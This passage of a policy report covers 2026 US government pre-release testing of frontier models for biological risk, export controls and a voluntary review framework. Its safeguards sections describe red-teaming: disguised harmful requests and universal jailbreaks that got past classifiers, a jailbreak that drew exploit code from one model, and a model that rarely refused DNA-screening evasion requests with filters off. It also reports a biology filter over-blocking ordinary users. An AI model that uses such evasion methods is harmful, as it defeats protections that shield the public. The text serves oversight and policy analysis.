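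Without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables. When the institute let it use bioinformatics software, which biologists use to analyse genetic data, it beat both the experts and the other models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison model, and tools also improved its answers, particularly on sequences.

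The most useful finding is that the same model did worse or better than experts depending on the software tools it had, so a tester who only asked it questions would have underestimated it. But the test had no human users, so it couldn't measure uplift, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than working one out. The institutes also spent far less on running the models than hiring a person to do the tasks would cost, and they noted that a bigger budget might have produced better results.

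The US and UK institutes have published little about their biology findings. Their public summary for o1 reports that it solved 45% of the US institute's 40 cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models, but it describes the biology results without giving figures. The UK institute ran its own biology tests on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published none of the results. The technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also warns readers not to treat its conclusions as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

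Another weakness of LAB-Bench is that its questions are public. A model may have seen them in training, and its score would then partly reflect memory. CAISI now has research agreements with SecureBio, RAND, Scale AI and others, and NIST's slides list access to private benchmarks among the benefits. The first benchmark from the Scale partnership came out in October 2026, but it covers chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on ambiguous dual-use topics. Models generally answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find that pattern.

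### TRAINS and classified testing

Much of the government's knowledge about biological weapons is outside the Commerce Department. In November 2024, the US institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to draw on it. The founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were participating, and CAISI still led the taskforce.

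The members contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their remit covers chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber and conventional military risks. Specialists from the NIH and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests of o1. Such specialists can judge whether an answer would work in practice, which AI engineers usually can't. The institutes did not publish the specialists' own conclusions.

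NIST reports that the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. It gives no biological example, but an agency may know from intelligence which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and a test built around those steps would be more informative than one built from published papers. The questions would reveal that intelligence, so the agency would have to ask them on systems it trusts. Outsiders could not check such a test, and some of the company's staff would probably lack the clearance to read the results.

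The findings also go to other parts of the government. According to NIST's slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". An agency might want to know what an adversary could do with a model, or what the agency could do with it. This could make a developer more cautious about what it shares. The slides, from March 2026, list the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, as a member. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that same month.

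### Attacking the safeguards

To find out whether a model's safeguards work, testers have to turn them on and try to get past them. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in most cases got answers that the safeguards should have prevented, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The UK institute added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got round the safeguards. These tests covered harmful requests in general, and both institutes pointed out that a developer may have other defences against misuse.

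By 2025 the testers were attacking safeguards while the developer was still building them. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it used to protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the scores the classifiers gave each message, so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding. During critical phases, they were in daily contact with Anthropic.

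The government testers found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and built automated systems to improve their attacks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but in one case it restructured the whole safeguard because a patch would have stopped one attack but not related ones. These changes suggest that the testing did more than confirm what the company already believed. Anthropic did not say which institute found which weakness, so it is unclear from its account how much CAISI could have done alone.

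OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published the same day, 12 September 2025, describes similar work but separates the two institutes' roles more clearly. UK AISI red-teamed the biology safeguards. CAISI had evaluated the models' capabilities in chemistry and biology, and had separately looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate software for its user. CAISI found two flaws and combined them with another attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It has since named both institutes as partners in strengthening biosecurity, but its detailed account of biology safeguard testing is about UK AISI's work.

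UK AISI began that work in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of the models with certain guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations, and switch off individual protections to test the rest. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

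The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained its classifiers in response to some and corrected how it had set up the product or enforced its policies in response to others. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

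The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, since OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts and shown the testers how the safeguards worked. A weakness they found might therefore be very hard for an outsider to find. But real attackers can keep trying for months after a release. Neither company published how often attacks succeeded before and after its repairs. Their accounts are good evidence that the testers found real problems and that the companies fixed them, but they don't show how many problems remained.

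### What the developer learns, and what the public learns

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and did the same for OpenAI with o1. They published their reports four weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. Neither report describes any change the company made in response.

A private test from late 2026 shows more clearly how a finding can affect a release. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that it received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. When SecureBio tested an early version with the biological classifiers off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. With all the protections on, every request failed. Users would therefore have been blocked, but the protection depended almost entirely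 on the classifiers. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

CAISI has published nothing comparable about a recent American model. The last government findings on an American model's biological capabilities appear to be those on o1, from December 2024. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. NIST did not break the total down by subject, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations covered biology. The total may also include evaluations done after release, since the agreements cover those too. The inclusion of unreleased models is not evidence that a test stopped any of them from being released.

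Most of CAISI's published assessments are of Chinese models, and these cover little biology. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro included biology in a general science benchmark. The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more useful because it includes a test of biology safeguards.

For that test, CAISI asked several models sensitive biological questions and recorded how often they complied and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, with or without a public jailbreak. CAISI's written findings give this order without percentages. Because the questions are private, developers can't train on them, but readers can't judge how dangerous they are. CAISI didn't score the answers for accuracy, so a model that gave detailed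 nonsense would seem less safe than one that gave a short, correct answer.

The American models also had their public classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals from its training, as it would if someone ran it on their own computer. This fairly compares what users can get, but it doesn't show that the American companies are better at training models to refuse. Users can also remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so CAISI treats the result as a lower limit on misuse.

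The assessment's closest numerical measure of biological knowledge is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 90.9%, Mythos Preview 92.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%, with margins of error of about two percentage points. The scores are too close to distinguish most of these models, and the questions don't test whether a model could help with a pathogen.

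### What the agreements leave open

NIST has described the agreements in announcements and slides without mentioning any power to stop a release. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company can release a model even after CAISI reports a serious problem. Doing so would be risky, since the government would know about the danger and has other ways to apply pressure. NIST also does not mention a minimum testing period. A company could, in principle, hand over a model so late that the testers had time for only the simplest checks.

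NIST has also not described how long the government may keep using a version without safeguards after testing, or whether any agency may hold a copy. A thief would want this version most. This matters less when testers work through a company's cloud service, because the company can end their access. That may not be possible in classified testing if the model has to run on government systems.

The slides include a promise to share results confidentially, but no explanation of who decides what to publish or whether a company can object. Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers prototypes and lists of known weaknesses, which they probably wouldn't have done if the results were going to be published immediately, and a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. But SecureBio published the dates of its test, the versions it examined and a serious weakness without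 explaining how to exploit it, so the need for confidentiality doesn't fully explain why the government publishes so little. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

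## How Washington reviewed, limited and suspended releases in 2026

The unpublished framework came out of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can choose whether to show the government their models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two new Anthropic models. Officials took both steps in response to the risk of hacking. The steps matter for biosecurity because officials could respond to a biological risk in the same ways, and because the order leaves out biology.

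### The June order

The administration had generally resisted oversight of AI developers. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes its change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the executive order would make American companies less competitive. The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

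In the order as issued, Trump assigned the main work to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

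Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Those partners would normally get the model before the public, so the government could see it well over a month before most users do. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could take part and still give officials only a few days.

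The order does not mention biology. Trump wrote of confronting "any and all threats to our country", but every instruction that follows concerns computer security. The order mentions rural hospitals only because they have networks to defend. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore stay below the threshold, however much it might help someone make a biological weapon.

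In practice the gap is probably smaller, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. The government could get access to a model because of its hacking ability and then ask it about viruses, unless the terms of access restricted how officials could use it. The order allows such restrictions, and it doesn't require anyone to ask about viruses. Biological testing still depends on CAISI's agreements with developers. *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that these agreements cover biosecurity and chemical weapons.

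Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". The law firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, but this overlooks the testing agreements CAISI announced four weeks earlier.

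The promise not to require licences applies only to that section of the order. The order's closing provisions preserve the powers that agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The confidential framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together some of the framework's contents from press reports and people familiar with the process.

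As Nolan describes it, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review. They reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible instead of copies saved partway through development. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The company's employees would have limited access, so a developer might be unable to use its model internally while the government examined it.

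"National security risks" is broader than the June order's "cyber capabilities" and would naturally include help with a biological weapon. But the broader phrase may make little difference if the NSA's hacking tests still determine which models qualify, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

Testers who examine a nearly finished model see something close to what users will get, but the developer has little time to fix any safeguard problems they find. If, two weeks before launch, they found a flaw in the biology safeguards as serious as the one that made Anthropic restructure its classifiers, the developer would have to delay the release, patch the flaw or accept it.

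Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials also left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the document published. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor a company has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. A lack of news about biological findings is therefore not evidence that reviewers looked for any or that they found none.

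### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using either model. This account of what triggered the ban comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also relied on the company for it.

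*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

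Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department had lifted the export controls by 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other partners, some of which were foreign.

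According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and hands the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, its opinion either came too late or had too little influence to prevent the suspension.

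### Why the case matters for biology

Fable 5 went offline because of a dispute about hacking, according to Anthropic, the Associated Press and MeriTalk, none of which mentions a biological finding. The shutdown affected biologists less than programmers because a separate filter was already blocking almost all biology queries.

The directive restricted who could use the models, not what they could ask. The government could respond to a biology jailbreak the same way, and a company that couldn't identify foreign nationals would again have to cut off everyone, including vaccine researchers and people using the model to write software. Strong safeguards wouldn't guarantee that a model stays available, since Anthropic said Fable 5 had the strongest it had ever applied. The suspension came three days after release, so developers can't assume that a model is safe from federal action once it has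 launched.

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that the administration's real goal was to block everyone, Americans included. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which gives this some support. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and only a small group of trusted partners had Mythos 5, so the jailbreak alone doesn't explain why the government restricted both. But the government let American organisations have Mythos 5 back first, which suggests that it cared about foreign access. Swire compared the case to the early 1990s, when the United States treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. The Clinton administration loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

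A suspension over biology might be harder to end. Anthropic could test whether other models produced the same code when given the same task, which helped it argue that the danger was small. Judging whether a biological answer would work takes specialists, who may disagree, and sometimes a laboratory. CAISI could still test whether a new classifier blocked a known technique, but officials would have less evidence of how much harm the technique could have done.

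This power also depends on the developer running the model itself. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because users reached it through the company's services and those of its cloud partners. A directive could not switch off copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the jailbreak was serious enough

Officials had become more worried since earlier in the year, when Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use against critical networks. If that warning was right, the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from having the same abilities. A bypass within days of launch was a reason to wonder what other attackers might find. The administration also had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak was, and wrongly allowing access to the model could have been much harder to reverse than a few weeks without it.

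Anthropic replied that the Fable 5 bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. The company found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak can get past a classifier without producing anything dangerous. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak produces a wide range of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor and reported that nobody had found a universal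 jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

The comparison with other models is persuasive evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got from the same technique. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, if the company's tests were accurate, removing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers, who could have used other models.

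The suspension also took a useful tool away from defenders. Mozilla said its Firefox team had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, which they said could slow the people trying to fix flaws before hackers exploit them. Swire said the United States would harm its own security if its allies' banks and utilities could not use the best tools.

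Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The criteria were written for hacking, and not all of them would transfer well to biology. The effort criterion gives a high score to a jailbreak that works with a single prompt. In biology, most of the effort would come later, in the laboratory, so a score based on prompting would be a poor measure of the danger. The criterion about existing tools fits better because it is close to a definition of uplift.

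When the models became available again, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside evaluators, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat intelligence reports. The promise of early access applies to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security", so it could cover biology, which was not part of the dispute. Some of this cooperation already existed, and it is unclear how much the suspension added. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

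### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The government took a milder approach to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which had to withdraw models that people were already using. On 26 June, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was restricting the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. According to the Associated Press, access would temporarily be limited to a select group of government-approved customers.

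OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI must have known that officials had other options.

The arrangement resembled the June order's provision for "trusted partners", although officials had not yet finished the framework for choosing them. It also moved part of the decision about who may use a model from the developer to the government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

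Approving customers gives the government much more detailed control than approving a release. People with different politics objected to how the government was using its influence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to oversee frontier models.

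OpenAI's own position allowed for a strong federal role. Its paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the government has abilities that no company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in chemical and biological defence. It also argues for making choices about frontier AI through democratic processes. A customer list that officials approve in private is hard to reconcile with that argument.

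Applying this approach to biology would require different criteria. Under the June order, officials help choose partners who will promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Those criteria might justify giving a model to a bank or power company, but they provide little guidance on whether a university virology group should have one, or what officials should check first.

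OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for federal review. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive" and told Axios that working with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable. His comment shows that a review took place, but not whether it covered biology or led OpenAI to change anything, and the results are confidential. Altman also had little reason to criticise officials who would probably review OpenAI's next model.

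### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The signatories differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed but was not among the five companies with agreements in May.

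Unlike the June order, the accord names biosecurity. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments:

- internal controls that watch for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks while a model is in training or in use, and that stop it from hacking or getting into systems it shouldn't;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
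- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls and monitoring work properly;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives the reports.

None of the four requires government approval before a release. The auditor's job is also narrow, since an auditor could confirm that a company's biology monitoring works as the company intended without judging how much the model would help someone make a weapon or whether the company had set its threshold at the right level.

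The administration announced no way to enforce the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start. Alex Pascal, who runs a technology research centre at Harvard, argued that reducing AI's harms would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

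Voluntary promises may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If someone used a model in an attack, a court might compare the developer's controls with those in the accord. That would give companies a reason to take the accord seriously, but a court would make the comparison only after the harm had occurred.

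### From October to December 2026

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, took over getting the accord implemented. At its first meeting in mid-October, it asked the president's science and technology advisers to examine three areas of risk, one of them biosecurity and dual-use applications, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations should arrive around February 2027.

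Its charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials could then learn about jailbreaks more consistently. But people constantly try to bypass these safeguards, so the requirement could also flood officials with trivial reports unless it distinguished minor jailbreaks from serious ones.

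On 3 December, the companies that had signed the accord met members of the force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

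The companies also promised to publish a plan for their technical controls by the end of December. CNA's version of the White House statement omits some words about what those controls would cover. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the missing words as "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity".

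Even with those words, the stated purpose of the controls is to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, such as by breaking into a computer. A person who persuades a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus doesn't need it to access any such system. A company could meet the stated purpose and do little about that kind of misuse, so the plans will be more informative about biosecurity than the promise to write them.

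Congress may go further. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, her bill on frontier AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand reporting of safety incidents, and she might advance it without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have explicit authority to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Such a law could set out what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal, and it would not have to depend on a user's nationality.

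## How a biology filter decides what to block

The June order and the September accord leave developers to decide which biology questions their models should answer. Anthropic has described in some detail how it decides this for Fable 5. The company blocked nearly all biology questions when it released the model in June 2026, and let many more everyday questions through two months later.

### From written rules to a weaker model

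The filter starts as a set of written rules that separate restricted biology from biology the model may discuss. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's *constitution* and uses them to prepare training data, the examples from which the classifier learns. One rule might allow questions about flu symptoms, and another might restrict questions about making a flu virus spread more easily. After training, the classifier has to sort questions that nobody anticipated, so it sometimes blocks permitted questions and misses restricted ones.

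A classifier of this kind usually gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. A lower cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic divides biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign, and clearly benign. It blocks the first two. As with hacking, it also blocks part of the third as a safety margin, in case a harmful request looks slightly more benign than it is.

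The classifiers check the user's latest message along with the model's memory of earlier chats, search results, uploaded files and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A harmless question can therefore trigger a block because of a paper the user attached. The classifiers also check the model's answers and can stop them partway through.

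When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation, and the app notifies the user of the switch. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back to Fable 5, which may trigger the filter again because the flagged message is still there. For programmers who build on the model, the default is different. Their software receives a refusal with a reason, and they have to set up the fallback themselves.

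This design relies partly on the fallback model being weaker. At launch the fallback was Opus 4.8, which could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Biology requests now fall back to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 in every area, so a blocked user, whether a student or an attacker, probably gets more help today than in June. For this reason, Opus 5 has its own, narrower filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a small set of higher-risk requests either go to a less capable model or get no answer.

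### Why nearly all biology was off limits at launch

Earlier Claude models had a filter for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Fable 5 kept it. In the launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that filter alone because it was worried about well-resourced malicious actors using its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

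Some of the evidence came from an exercise with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Anthropic reported that two of the three generalist teams beat every team with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

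The result is striking, but the exercise was very small. All six teams had the model, so the comparison with unaided work depends on the graders' estimates, and nobody tested the plans on a plant. Anthropic still considered the result the strongest single sign that the model might be approaching CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons.

The launch post put more emphasis on a second test, in which Mythos 5 had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus, used in gene therapy to carry DNA into cells, would still assemble their outer shells. It beat an AI model built specifically for proteins. But the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, shows that every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward did too. That would include Opus 4.8, the original fallback, so the headline result is a weaker reason than it looks for sending biologists to that model. Mythos 5 stood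 out more clearly when the testers supplied potentially misleading training data, because its performance held up while the other models' performance fell.

Still, the test illustrates why a narrow filter might fail. Questions about known weapons often mention recognisable pathogens or methods, but a question about how a mutation changes a viral shell does not. Anthropic had no filter that could reliably separate gene therapy from weapons work, so it blocked most of the field.

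Reported rates of fallbacks and refusals vary widely. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback of any kind in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible because most people don't use the model for biology, and those who do could have run into the biology filter almost immediately.

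### What changed in August

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. On 7 August, the company announced that biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. According to the help page, the update took effect on 6 August for Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow.

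Patients and students gained the most, because Fable 5 became much more likely to help interpret a lab result, understand a symptom or study for a biology course. Healthcare professionals could also get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and the help page also lists drug design. The page describes the filter as covering "a large fraction" of dual-use queries, so some presumably get through. Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, and plans to serve those users through vetted access.

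A developer can reduce fallbacks by making the classifier more accurate or by moving the line, and Anthropic appears to have done both. It reported that the new classifier was better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the line moving into what had been the safety margin. That margin also gave some protection against minor jailbreaks. With a thinner margin, a jailbreak that once unlocked only harmless requests might now unlock dual-use ones. Better accuracy could make up for this, but to tell whether it does, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests the new filter misses.

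In the August post, Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not give the false-negative rate.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 100 are harmful. If the filter blocks 95% of the harmful queries and 10% of the benign ones, it blocks 95 harmful queries and 99,990 benign ones. Only about one in 1,050 blocked queries is harmful.

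This happens even though the filter is fairly accurate, because harmful queries are so rare. A small error rate applied to almost a million harmless queries produces far more blocks than a high detection rate applied to a hundred harmful ones. Cutting the false positives by 85% leaves about 15,000, which is a large improvement for users. The number of missed attacks depends on what happened to detection at the same time:

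| | Original filter | New filter, detection still 95% | New filter, detection down to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries caught | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful queries missed | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Benign queries blocked | 99,990 | about 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| Fall in total blocks | – | 84.9% | 84.9% |

In the last column, the filter misses four times as many harmful queries as before, yet the fall in total blocks is the same to one decimal place because harmful queries make up too little of the total to affect it. An announcement that fallbacks fell by 85% is therefore good evidence that users will see fewer blocks, but it barely helps readers judge whether safety improved or worsened.

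The example treats every query as separate, but the queries in a real attack are related. Someone developing a weapon would probably need many answers, and each failed attempt would give the company another chance to notice. But a jailbreak that works once may work every time. A filter that misses 5% of harmful queries could therefore stop nearly all attackers, or let a skilled one through repeatedly.

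A false-negative rate is also hard to measure. A company can count how many harmful questions in a test set get past the filter, but it has no count of the real ones it never noticed, and attackers may phrase their questions differently from those in the test. A result on a private test set would still be informative, and publishing the percentage would not tell an attacker how to get past the filter. Anthropic published a comparable figure in June for its new hacking classifier.

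### The dispute over blocked questions

When Fable 5 launched, it would not answer anything asked by Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'—or the word 'hello,'" he told Mint for *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He suspected that the biology in his chat history was setting off the filter. This is plausible, since the classifiers also check the model's memory. A filter that works this way would most often block people who discuss biology every day.

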